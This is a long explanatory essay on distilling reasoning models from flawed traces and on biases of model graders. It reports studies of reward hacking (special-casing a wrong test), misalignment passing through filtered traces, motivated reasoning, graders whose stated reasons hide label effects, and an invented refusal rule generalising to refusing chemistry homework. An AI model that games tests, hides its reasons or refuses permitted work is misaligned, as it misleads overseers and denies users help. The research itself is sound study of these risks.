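Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the two tasks depend on the trace to different degrees. An unfamiliar maze has a different layout on the same grid, whereas a harder arithmetic problem needs a longer chain of calculations, which eventually becomes too long for the model to complete without writing it down. They also cite earlier work in which meaningless filler tokens helped a model with a task that splits into parallel parts but did not replace ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The irrelevant maze logs may have helped similarly, by giving the model more computation before it answered.

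That does not explain why students trained on irrelevant logs sometimes outperform those trained on correct ones. On mazes from a second generator, the swapped-log student solved 89.1% and the correct-log student 56.2%. On cave-like mazes that neither had trained on, they solved 95.4% and 62.1%. Valmeekam and colleagues think that consistency matters more than meaning. When they swapped only some of the logs, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. A student trained only on irrelevant logs can learn to ignore them when it writes the path, but a student trained on a mixture cannot distinguish the useful logs from the irrelevant ones. Relying on the log may also be harder than ignoring it, because the student has to reproduce a long search without error.

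Some tasks hardly need a trace. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained small students to answer questions about a passage, using examples that paired the right answer with a trace citing the wrong fact. The wrong traces did not consistently lower accuracy. In one example, a Llama student's trace cites a man's job at an air force college in 1959, but its answer correctly names the museum where he worked in the 1960s. The student could find that answer in the passage without the trace.

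The scrambled traces in the table show how damaged a trace can be and still help the student. Puduppully and colleagues shuffled the tokens in each trace's opening sentences and left the rest unchanged. Scrambling the first 10% of sentences, which affected 21% of the tokens, did no measurable harm. The opening steps are often simple, and the student could still read their names and numbers. Scrambling 30% of sentences (29% of tokens) lowered the student's score by 24 points on problems with 15 operations and by about 30 points on problems with 23. That student still did much better than one trained without traces, although none of the traces it wrote passed the checker.

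Training only on correct traces does not guarantee valid reasoning either. When the student trained this way answered correctly, its trace was invalid 0.5% of the time on problems with 15 operations and 31.6% of the time on problems with 23. More than half of these invalid traces had no error in form or arithmetic and could be caught only by comparing them with the problem. In many, a step used a wrong quantity that happened to have the right value, or the trace later multiplied the mistake by zero. If this student were used as a teacher for harder problems, a filter that checks only final answers would keep all of these traces.

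### When reinforcement learning follows

Many developers fine-tune a model only to prepare it for reinforcement learning, which can undo much of the damage. Misra and colleagues trained each of their 361 students further with GRPO on the GSM8K training problems, using the correct answers for the rewards. Average accuracy returned to about 60% at every level of corruption, within half a point of the 60.71% that followed clean fine-tuning. The largest deficit from a corrupted set fell from almost 44 points after fine-tuning to 1.83 points after reinforcement learning.

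A few nonsensical examples were enough to prepare the student for reinforcement learning, which brought accuracy to 69.30% after fine-tuning on eight three-line traces with false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, but only to 35.00% without fine-tuning. Misra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning teaches the form of a solution and reinforcement learning teaches the reasoning. Form probably explains most of that gap, because their checker accepts an answer only after a particular marker and the model without fine-tuning produced badly formatted traces. With 32 attempts per problem, that model solved 80.1%, less than 10 points behind the other models.

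Eight traces with correct sums led to 60.93%, but the 69.30% is not evidence that false sums teach better than true ones. A gap of eight points between two such similar sets suggests that results vary a good deal from run to run. All of this evidence comes from one small model and one benchmark of easy problems.

Experiments on the game Countdown offer some independent support. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on traces in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked its work, set subgoals and abandoned failing attempts. After reinforcement learning, the student did equally well whether those traces had reached right or wrong answers. When the traces contained placeholder text instead, it scored about 30% to 35%, roughly the same as with no fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.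 A Qwen model that already checked its work and backtracked reached about 60%. Chandra and colleagues, who stopped after fine-tuning, found that training on right-answer traces gave scores 16 to 20 points higher on the same game than training on wrong-answer traces. The two projects used different models and traces, but their results are consistent with reinforcement learning replacing bad answers and keeping good habits.

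Reinforcement learning can correct a student's answers without correcting its reasoning. In the mazes, it raised the score of the student trained on swapped logs from 83.3% to 99.5%, compared with 89.6% for the student trained on correct logs, but the logs written by the swapped-log student were still invalid every time. Reinforcement learning also needs answers that can be checked, so it cannot repair the damage from bad data on proofs or advice.

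### What would settle the matter

The course-counting trace shows how most of these results can be true together. If it is one of a hundred counting solutions in the training data and the other 99 are sound, the student remains more likely to use the sound method, and the trace does little harm. If all hundred count the same case three times, the student learns to do that. It may still do well on a test with the original list of courses but fail once the list includes Music. Reinforcement learning could then discourage the habit if its problems expose the error and the student sometimes tries another method.

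This account is plausible, but it rests on comparisons between experiments that differ in many other ways. It also leaves out traces that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, which matter most to anyone who uses an answer filter. None of these experiments isolates such traces. Misra and colleagues came closest when they paired a wrong trace with the right answer, but there the answer contradicts the trace. In the course-counting trace, the false steps do add up to 9, so a student that learns from it has a method to copy.

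A decisive experiment would use problems whose steps a program can check, such as formal proofs or harder versions of the arithmetic problems. Each problem would have four traces of similar length and surprisal: a valid one, one with a random slip that leads to a wrong answer, one with a systematic error that leads to a wrong answer, and one with a systematic error that still leads to the right answer. The researchers would mix each flawed type with valid traces, varying the flawed share from a few per cent, which is realistic for filtered data, to 100%.

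The students should range from about 8 billion parameters to well over 100 billion, since the largest student in the experiments above had 32 billion and the most thorough set of corruptions was tested on a model with only 1 billion. Each student would be tested on problems at the training difficulty and well beyond it, before and after the same reinforcement learning. Each condition would need several training runs. The tests would have to be large, because at 70% accuracy it takes roughly 4,000 problems per student to distinguish a two-point difference from chance, or somewhat fewer if the researchers compare the students problem by problem.

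If traces with flawed reasoning but correct answers did no harm on the harder tests, developers could stop paying for step checks on data that has passed an answer filter. If the traces did harm that remained after reinforcement learning, checking the steps would be worth the expense even when every answer is right.

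## Should the student be judged by its answers or by its written reasoning?

Researchers disagree about training data partly because they disagree about what the student is for. Most of the experiments on wrong reasoning scored only the student's final answers. But people also read the student's reasoning traces, safety monitors search them for signs of bad intentions, and developers reuse them to train the next model. The same data can improve the answers and make the traces worse, so researchers who accept all the same measurements can still disagree about which data is better.

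### Better medical answers with worse explanations

*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, from May 2026, measured both the student's answers and its written reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote reasoning traces for practice questions from the US medical licensing exam, and the researchers fine-tuned the student, Qwen3-8B, on them. On 1,273 test questions, the student's accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.3% for a single answer and from 74.7% to 84.4% for a majority vote over 64 attempts. Its confidence also matched its accuracy more closely.

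The researchers then checked the facts in the traces:

1. Take one trace per question and split it into at most 12 steps by a fixed rule.
2. Show a model grader, Kimi-K2.6, the question, the options, the right answer and a single step.
3. Tell the grader to ignore tone and confidence, and to label the step's facts correct, wrong or uncertain.
4. Divide the number of wrong steps by the number of wrong and correct steps together.

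| Who wrote the traces | Correct steps | Wrong steps | Uncertain steps | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 7,081 | 3,117 | 997 | 30.6% |
| Student after training | 4,058 | 4,113 | 791 | 50.3% |
| Teacher | 5,700 | 1,194 | 301 | 17.3% |

The trained student made more wrong statements per question, 3.2 instead of 2.4, and fewer correct ones, about 3.2 instead of 5.6. Its traces were also shorter, but leaving out easy, true remarks can't fully explain the higher error rate, because that wouldn't add wrong statements.

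The student cannot have copied most of these errors, because the teacher's traces had fewer of them. The researchers think it learned to write like an expert without knowing enough medicine to get each statement right. Getting a multiple-choice question right depends little on the accuracy of those statements, since the student can rule out one disease for a false reason and still pick the right option.

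The accuracy gain is also smaller than it looks. The average share of the 64 attempts that gave the right option rose only from 71.4% to 76.2%. Voting magnifies a small shift like this when the vote is close. If 30 attempts give the right option and 34 give a wrong one, moving three votes makes the right option win. Of the 159 questions that the vote got right only after training, 123 had the right option in second place before training.

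### How far to trust the audit

The grader could have been reacting to the right answer, which it could see, or to the student's new style. When the researchers hid the answer on 500 of the questions, the error rate still rose from 28.8% before training to 46.2% after. To test for style, they had Kimi rewrite the untrained student's numbered lists as prose and the trained student's prose as numbered lists. The error rates were then 26.1% for the untrained student and 47.7% for the trained one.

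The claim that half the trained student's steps are wrong depends on Kimi, because two smaller graders support the direction of the change in error rate but not its size. The error rate rose from 9.7% to 17.3% with GLM-4-32B and from 18.2% to 26.0% with Hunyuan-A13B. Their agreement with each other, corrected for chance, was a modest 0.43 out of 1. They also left more than half of the steps unlabeled. If all the unlabeled steps were correct, the increases would shrink to 1.6 points and a quarter of a point.

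A clinical expert labelled 150 steps without knowing which model had written them. By the expert's labels, the error rate was 27.4% for the untrained student, 40.7% for the trained one and 2.4% for the teacher. If each model supplied about 50 steps, the standard error of the 13-point difference between the two students is about nine points, so chance alone could produce that difference. The teacher's lead over both students is much too large to be due to chance alone.

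The step-error rate rose from 22.1% to 37.5% on the 784 questions that the student answered correctly both before and after training. This is the most useful check for anyone selecting training data, because a filter that checks only answers would keep all of these traces. It would also keep the invalid traces that led to right answers in Puduppully and colleagues' arithmetic problems.

### Where the effect stops

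The researchers repeated the procedure with other students and subjects. The table gives accuracy from one attempt per question, and the medical rows use 500 questions.

| Student | Subject | Accuracy before and after | Step errors before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Medicine | 71.6 → 76.6 | 31.0 → 50.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Medicine | 74.6 → 80.8 | 31.5 → 37.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | Medicine | 81.8 → 84.2 | 22.8 → 30.6 |
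| Llama-3.1-8B | Medicine | 66.8 → 73.6 | 31.2 → 45.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Medicine | 48.6 → 67.6 | 56.5 → 49.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | School science | 92.6 → 94.6 | 9.2 → 8.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | School mathematics | 92.4 → 92.6 | 6.7 → 11.3 |

Mistral-7B started with so little medical knowledge that the teacher's traces improved both its answers and its reasoning steps. In school science, where explanations are short and closely tied to the answer, the error rate barely changed.

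The evidence is less clear in mathematics, where step errors also rose but accuracy did not. The teacher's own steps were wrong more often (8.8%) than the untrained student's, so the student may have learned some of its errors from the data. The problem therefore seems worst when a fairly capable student learns to give long, factual explanations for short answers. Much professional work outside medicine, such as legal advice, fits that description, but the audit did not test it.

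### Traces that teach and traces that people can follow

In the medical audit, the training traces were mostly sound. Bhambri and colleagues compared their students trained on wrong traces with others trained on correct ones, and scored the students' traces as well as their answers. Their main questions are about, for example, which employer a man had while he was also working somewhere else. Each trace contains the relation between the two periods, such as "during" or "overlap", and a fact from the passage, and a program can check both.

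| Student | Training data | Right answer | Right relation | Right fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Answers only | 60.3 | – | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Correct traces | 52.9 | 47.1 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Wrong traces | 63.9 | 20.4 | 56.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Answers only | 44.7 | – | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Correct traces | 39.6 | 39.1 | 79.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Wrong traces | 45.6 | 18.8 | 73.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Answers only | 82.9 | – | – |
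| Llama-3.1-8B | Correct traces | 82.0 | 60.0 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Wrong traces | 79.3 | 21.6 | 75.5 |

A developer who looked only at answers would choose incorrect traces for the two small students, but one who wanted to read the reasoning would choose correct traces for all three. The largest student does better on both answers and reasoning with correct traces, so the conflict between the two measures may fade as students improve. On a second set of questions, taken from web searches, even the small students gave more right answers after training on correct traces (26.3% against 20.3% for Qwen, and 33.7% against 28.9% for Llama).

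The check behind the last column seems lenient, since students trained to cite wrong facts still scored between 57% and 76% for citing the right one. The relation column is more believable, because students trained on wrong traces scored slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four relations.

Students trained on correct traces did not always write correct traces either. On a third set of simple reading puzzles, these students answered about 94% of questions correctly, but about 72% of all their responses combined a right answer with a wrong trace.

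Bhambri and colleagues also asked 100 people how easy different traces were to follow. They split the participants into four groups and showed each group five examples of one kind of trace. The participants gave scores out of 5.

| Kind of trace | Helped the reader understand the conclusion | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's traces | 3.31 | 4.65 |
| Summaries of R1's traces | 4.53 | 2.87 |
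| Explanations written afterwards | 4.29 | 2.92 |
| The short checkable traces | 4.86 | 2.31 |

R1's traces were the hardest to follow, yet training on them gave the highest accuracy for every student except Qwen3-8B. The short, checkable traces were the easiest to follow and gave the lowest accuracy. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should separate the text that trains a model from the text that people read.

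The ratings measure how clear a trace felt to participants, but no one tested whether they could find a mistake in it. A two-sentence trace will feel clearer than several pages of searching, whether or not it is true. Separating the two texts also has a drawback, because a summary written for readers may be pleasant and plausible but leave out the part of the reasoning that a safety monitor would need.

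### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

The faults described so far are visible in the student's traces, but training can also change a student in ways unrelated to the subject of the data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues called one such effect subliminal learning. They told a teacher to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and removed anything that was not a number. A student trained on the remaining numbers came to prefer owls.

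The effect also occurs with reasoning traces. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original experiments, in which students became misaligned, meaning that they gave harmful or malicious answers, after training on number lists, code or reasoning traces from a misaligned teacher. According to IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, the traces were solutions to mathematics problems, and filtering had removed every explicit sign of misalignment. A grader that checked each step of such a trace could find nothing wrong.

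The student usually has to start from the same base model as the teacher. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem by Cloud and colleagues that helps explain why. According to the theorem, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs, whatever its subject, moves such a student's weights towards the teacher's.

A model with two weights illustrates the idea. It multiplies two inputs by its weights and adds the results. The base model's weights are (0, 0), and acquiring a trait has changed the teacher's to (1, 2). On the input (1, 1), the teacher outputs 3 and the student outputs 0, so a training step raises both of the student's weights, say to 0.3. The student now outputs 0.3 on the input (0, 1), where the teacher outputs 2, although that input was not in the training data. If Δ is the change that gave the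 teacher its trait, *x* the training input and η the size of the step, the student's movement in the direction of Δ is proportional to

$$\eta\,(\Delta \cdot x)^2$$

A square cannot be negative, so no input can push the student against the trait. But a student that starts from different weights can move against it. For example, a student with weights (5, 0) outputs 5 on the input (1, 1), and training it to output 3 lowers both weights, which moves it against the trait.

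Even with a shared base, the theorem concerns weights and does not guarantee that a particular trait will appear. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect fragile in open models. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A number called the rank sets the size of this addition. In one experiment, a Qwen student named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher with a preference for wolves, this rose to 50.4% at rank 32 but only 22.0% at rank 256. Removing the system prompt, the standing instruction that had accompanied every training example, cut the rank-32 figure to 12.9%. With full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, the animal preferences did not transfer.

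The results for owls and wolves are reassuring, but they are weaker evidence about misalignment, which Nief and colleagues did not test, and about commercial models, whose fine-tuning methods are not public. Askin and colleagues did find that misalignment transfers, although they also used LoRA. In one of their experiments, the student wrote all the text and the teacher supplied only the probability of each token. The student still became misaligned, more so than with ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text. Inspecting the text could not have prevented this, because the teacher wrote none of it.

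Egan and colleagues therefore look for the trait in the weights. They fine-tune the same base model separately on several data sets from one teacher and compare the changes. A skill such as programming should change the weights by very different amounts across data sets, while a hidden trait should change them by about the same amount each time. Suppose three data sets move the model by 8, 2 and 5 along a skill direction and by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 along a trait direction. The skill has the larger average, but dividing each average by its variance gives about 0.8 for the skill and 150 for the trait. The method recovered animal preferences without anyone specifying the trait in advance, and removing the direction it found hardly affected the student's other abilities. But it always returns some direction, so a person still has to determine whether that direction is a trait.

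### Honest answers with suspicious reasoning

Other traits pass to the student through the meaning of the traces, where a careful reader could notice them. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025) is about reward hacking, in which a model satisfies a check without doing the task. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini short programming problems with one wrong test among those listed. A correct program would fail that test, and passing it required a special case written only for the test.

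1. Tell the model to pass the tests even if this takes a special case. It cheated in 28% of its attempts.
2. Sample ten attempts per problem and keep only honest programs, checked by a model grader and then by hand. This left 146 examples.
3. Replace the instruction to pass the tests with an ordinary prompt.
4. Fine-tune the same model on the result.

The trained model cheated more often on new problems of the same kind than it had before training, although it had learned only from programs written without cheating. When the researchers left the original instruction in the training prompts, cheating fell.

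The traces suggest a reason. Half of them mentioned the tests, 32% included a stated intention to pass them, and 20% identified one as wrong. In one example, the task is to return the smallest of three numbers, and a test wrongly expects 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. The trace discusses a workaround for the bad test, settles on writing the correct logic first, and ends with a correct program. An answer filter would accept this trace, and so would most checks of step validity, because it contains no false statements.

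Subliminal learning could also explain the result, since the student and the teacher were the same model. To test this, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same 146 examples. Cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often to begin with. Every model cheated more after this training than after training with the original instruction left in. The researchers conclude that the content of the reasoning matters. But that comparison also changes the prompt, and they did not run the most direct test, which would be to train a model on the programs without the reasoning. They don't think this mechanism explains the cheating of today's leading models.

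A forum post from November 2026, *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (Koghuashvili, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It used a teacher that favoured gambles and sometimes invented justifications for them. Students learned to rationalise even from dilemmas in which either choice was allowed, so no answer in the data broke a rule. The habit transferred to Gemma and Llama students as well as to a Qwen student like the teacher, which makes a purely subliminal explanation unlikely. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed more generally that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

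### When only the answer is used

It is reasonable to ignore the traces in some applications. If a program runs the student's code against reliable tests and nobody reads the reasoning, a false statement in it does no harm. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* itself accepts that answer metrics are the right ones when the answer is the only product. Insisting on correct traces can even reduce accuracy. Bhambri and colleagues' smallest Qwen student was 11 points less accurate when it learned from correct traces than when it learned from wrong ones.

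However, judging a student only by its answers requires testing it broadly, including on questions far from the training data. The student in the reward-hacking experiment had learned only from honest programs, and researchers found its fault by looking for cheating in the new programs it wrote. A student that has absorbed a teacher's misalignment from mathematics traces may do well on a mathematics test but give harmful medical advice.

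The argument also fails once the student becomes a teacher. Judged by its majority vote, the medical student looks like a better source of training data than the untrained model, but the audit found that its traces contain more false statements even when the answer is right. It is unknown how much these traces would harm a second student. To find out, researchers could train one copy of a model on the traces written before distillation and another on those written afterwards, using only the 784 questions that both versions answered correctly, and then score each copy's answers and steps.

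## Where model graders of reasoning go wrong

Developers use model graders when a task has no answer key, as with a refusal, a diagnosis or a piece of advice, or when they care about the steps as well as the answer. Experts can judge such text, but they are slow and expensive. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 134 medical studies from January 2023 to February 2026 that used a language model as a grader. In the studies that also collected human ratings, the graders often agreed moderately or strongly with experts, but agreement varied a good deal from task to task.

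### From a grade to a training set

A grade can be a score, a label such as "safe", a choice between two traces, or the position of the first wrong step. For the course-counting trace, a grader might give 2 out of 5 for validity, prefer a solution by subtraction, or identify step 2 as the first wrong step. A score is the easiest to turn into a cut-off. A choice between two traces doesn't show whether either is good. The position of the first wrong step is the easiest verdict for a person to check.

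Safety training shows how a grade becomes a filter. In one approach, called deliberative alignment, a model writes reasoning with a set of safety rules in its prompt and then learns from that reasoning. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-S*, describe a version aimed at jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training:

1. Give the model a request and the rules. Begin its reasoning with a flawed passage, usually from an answer it wrote without the rules.
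2. Let it continue the reasoning and answer.
3. If it fails to refuse a harmful request, try again with a hint that the request is harmful and the opening may be flawed.
4. Have a grader called WildGuard check the results. Keep the traces that refuse a harmful request or help with a harmless one.
5. Fine-tune the original model on these traces, and use the new model to write the next round.

After two rounds, a 14-billion-parameter student gave safe responses to 93.6% of jailbreak prompts, up from 21.9% before training. Wu and colleagues scored these tests with a grader other than WildGuard, so the student could not score well merely by fitting its responses to WildGuard.

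This pipeline is a safety version of the answer filter, because it grades only the outcome, not the reasoning. Suppose a user asks how to make a nerve agent, and the model refuses because "the rules forbid chemistry". The trace passes, but a student model that learns from it may also refuse to help with chemistry homework. A grader would have to read the reasoning to catch the invented rule. The hint in step 3 also has a familiar weakness, which is that it tells the model which verdict to reach.

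### Knowing how the trace ends

A right answer is some evidence that a trace's steps are sound, because right answers usually come from sound reasoning. A grader told that the answer is right may therefore rely on it instead of checking the steps. Suppose half of a set of traces have wrong answers, and all of these contain a bad step, as do a quarter of the traces with right answers. A grader that looked only at the answers would classify 87.5% of the traces correctly, but it would approve every trace that reached the right answer despite a bad step. An answer filter misses these same traces.

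The evidence for this leniency is indirect. Ye and colleagues used step scores to discard half of a set of right-answer traces and removed only about two thirds of the flawed ones, but the scorer may simply have missed the errors. In the medical audit, the grader reported slightly lower error rates when the right answer was hidden from it, the opposite of what leniency would cause. A direct test would show a grader the same flawed steps twice, once with the right answer at the end and once with a wrong one.

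Deleting the final answer before grading is an easy precaution, but the last steps often reveal it. For example, the course-counting trace still contains 3 + 3 + 3 after the answer is deleted.

Later steps can influence a grader's judgement of an earlier step in a similar way. When Do and colleagues hid the later steps, graders agreed much better with human labels of correctness. But this requires a separate judgement for each step, so a trace of 200 steps needs 200 judgements, each with more text to read than the last.

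### Format, length, order and tone

Graders also respond to how a text looks. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured this using pairs of responses with the same content, so an unbiased grader should call each pair a tie. In some pairs, one response used markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, and the other was plain prose. In others, padding made one response almost three times as long. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the formatted or longer version minus the share against it. Without ties, a score of 0.76 would mean the grader chose the formatted version 88% of the time.

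| Grader | Preference for formatting | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting had the largest effect on every grader except Llama. To check whether formatting made the texts easier to read, two people judged 30 of the same pairs. They preferred the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five graders chose it in 73% to 97% of pairs.

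In Soumik's test, the order of the responses hardly mattered, with scores of 0.04 or less, although earlier research had treated order as a major problem. Order has probably become a smaller problem, but the test was easy because it used two identical responses, and a grader can notice the match and call a tie. Order has more room to matter when the responses differ. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) swapped the order of differing responses and found that Qwen3-4B, a small model, kept its verdict on only 83% of pairs, or 91% when it reasoned before deciding. Soumik also cites a 2026 benchmark on which eight of nine graders tended to choose the first response regardless of content.

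Length bias now depends on the model. When one response in a pair was padded, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one, while Llama and the two Gemini models preferred the longer one. All five models could recognise useful length, preferring the complete response in 88% to 100% of pairs when Soumik cut off the end of the other. The models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer graders may behave differently.

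A grader's preferences for format and length can distort a comparison between teachers. If one teacher writes plain paragraphs and another uses headings, the grader may choose between them by format rather than by the quality of their reasoning. A preference for length can also make a grader look better than it is, because longer traces tended to produce better students in the January study of eleven teachers.

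Asking the grader to reason before it judges also makes it less likely to be swayed by padding. When Jayarao and colleagues had another model lengthen the worse response in each pair, Qwen3-4B's consistency score was 73.9 without reasoning and 83.5 with it.

In Soumik's most successful remedy, the grader scores both responses on five criteria and reasons step by step, then repeats the process with the order reversed. If the two verdicts disagree, the result counts as a tie. This raised agreement with human preferences by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reached 71.0%, the highest of any combination. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were too small to distinguish from chance. A grader that agrees with people more often may still favour headings, and a developer can address that more directly by converting every trace to plain text.

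Tone is harder to remove. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, report that signs of confidence can shift a grader's verdict and its explanation even when the summaries it compares are identical. They also cite earlier research in which models marked down expressions of uncertainty but people did not. This could be a problem for grading reasoning traces, because a remark such as "perhaps these cases overlap" may be what a student needs to learn. Hartman and colleagues made traces less useful to students by deleting such sentences.

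### Text from related models

Developers often use the same model, or two models from the same company, to write training data and grade the results. In *Preference Leakage* (2025), Li, Sun and colleagues tested how this affects the grades. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash answer the same 30,000 prompts and trained a copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Gemini then each compared the two trained copies' responses to new questions.

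The score measures how far each grader favours its own student. Suppose GPT-4o picks its own student in 60% of comparisons, while Gemini picks that student in 40%. GPT-4o's figure is then 20% above the average of 50%. If Gemini favours its own student by the same margin, the score for the pair is 20%. The table gives the actual scores for different relations between the grader and the model that wrote the training data.

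| Relation of the writer to the grader | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the grader's text, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Writer trained on the grader's text, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Different model in the same series | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series | 2.8% |

The effect is not universal. When Li, Sun and colleagues paired GPT-4o with Llama 3.3, the score was close to zero for both student models. All the large scores in the main experiment involve Gemini, so a developer cannot predict the size of the bias from the relation alone.

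The graders favoured their own students' responses even though they identified them no better than by guessing when Li, Sun and colleagues asked them to. The responses did carry recognisable traces of their teachers, since a small classifier trained to tell three students apart identified the writer 82.4% of the time. Much of the difference was in style and formatting. In a later version of the GPT and Gemini comparison, rewriting the responses in a neutral style cut the favouritism score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and neutral formatting cut it to 9.8%.

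The bias was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics problems, and larger on writing and programming. It is therefore likely to be worst on open-ended tasks, where developers have the fewest alternatives to a model grader.

An unrelated grader, the obvious remedy for self-preference, can be hard to find because many models are trained partly on other models' text and their makers often don't disclose this. Such training produced almost as much bias as using the same model. A more capable grader may not help either, since Soumik cites 2026 research in which self-preference was not strongly linked to capability.

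If no unrelated grader is available, a developer can measure the bias on separate examples and adjust the grades. Li, Sun and colleagues tested this calibration on pairs that people had labelled, comparing how often GPT-4 wrongly preferred a related student with how often it wrongly preferred the other model. Calibration reduced the difference between the two error rates from 17.8 points to 7.3. Changing the prompt and paraphrasing the responses did not reduce it. This is surprising because neutral rewriting did work, and it suggests that the type of rewriting matters.

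### Problems the grader cannot solve

Checking a solution is usually easier than finding one, but a grader still has to know enough to notice a mistake. A grader that would count the same three course choices three times when solving a problem will probably approve a trace that does so. Li, Li and colleagues warn that in medicine a grader may share the weaknesses of the model it grades.

*No Free Labels* (2025) tested model graders on 1,200 responses that people had labelled. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the paper, graders did poorly on questions they could not answer themselves. Giving them a human-written reference answer greatly improved their agreement with human labels and reduced their preference for their own text.

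Jayarao and colleagues compared several ways to help Qwen3-4B grade responses. The model had to pick the better of two, so guessing would score 50%.

| Help given to the grader | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 |
| A reference answer by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 |
| A written rubric | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 |

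Having the grader reason before judging helped most on difficult chat and reasoning tasks, and used less than twice as much compute on average. Showing the grader seven worked examples took about eight times the compute and improved results less than half as much. On safety, the rubric worked best, presumably because a grader cannot deduce a policy it has not been given. The rubric defined a proper refusal and penalised needless ones. Even with reasoning, the smallest model tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below 50% on difficult chat and safety.

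A reference answer must come from a source more reliable than the grader, and for the strongest teachers' traces there may be no such source. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves a related limit on methods that use a few trustworthy labels to correct the bias in many model grades. If the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, no such method can reduce the number of trustworthy labels needed by more than half, so an evaluation that needed 1,000 expert labels would still need at least 500. The theorem concerns the evaluation of a whole model. Selecting single traces is harder because errors no longer average out.

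### Text with almost nothing in it

A grader that looks for mistakes will find none in an empty trace. Some ways of combining step scores, such as multiplying them, have the same weakness. If a grader gives each of three steps in a calculation a score of 0.98, the product is 0.94, but the single line "17 × 24 = 408" counts as one step and scores 0.98. A trace with no steps gets a product of 1, which is a perfect score.

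Chat graders have a similar problem. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of model graders, cites research in which "null models", which return the same text whatever the question, achieved high win rates on automatic benchmarks. The title of another 2025 paper, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describes the extreme case.

Before grading, a simple program can fix this fault by discarding traces that are too short to contain a solution and traces whose text is identical for different problems.

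### Reasons that leave out the cause

Many graders give a reason with each grade. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether a developer could find these faults by reading the reasons. The researchers gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. Each text had an arbitrary label, for example that an expert had written it or that it dated from 1950. The researchers then swapped the labels without changing the texts.

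GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72% of pairs when it was labelled as from 2025 and the second as from 1950, but in only 42% when the dates were swapped. Its share rose from 44% to 62% when the first answer was labelled as an expert's and the second as from an unknown source, compared with the reverse. Gemini's choices shifted less with the dates, by 16 points, but on the stories they shifted by 22 points towards the one labelled as human-written. Some of the other shifts were only three to seven points, which could be chance with 100 pairs.

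In their reasons, the graders praised clarity, fluency or completeness and never mentioned a label. The prompt may have contributed to this by asking for the choice before the reason, so each grader had already chosen when it began to explain.

Labels like these are common in collections of traces, which may record the teacher's name, the date or a mark for passing an earlier check. A developer should remove them before grading. Tapwal and colleagues also change the order of work, in a method they call proof before preference:

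1. The grader writes notes on each text for every criterion and quotes its evidence.
2. It scores the texts from those notes, which it can no longer edit.
3. It adds up the scores and ranks the texts.

They report that this made verdicts and explanations much more stable when the labels changed, on 1,000 summaries. It should also work for reasoning traces, where the quotation would be the suspect step, but they tested it only on summaries.

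A grader's stated reasons can hide what influenced its judgment, so finding new faults takes experiments. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou et al., 2026) automates the search. A second model rewrites the worse of two responses to make it more appealing in some irrelevant way, while trying to preserve its answer. If the grader now prefers that response, it must explain its choice at length, and the second model uses the explanation to propose new biases. *BIASSCOPE* keeps a proposed bias only if adding the supposedly appealing feature to other responses makes the grader err more often.

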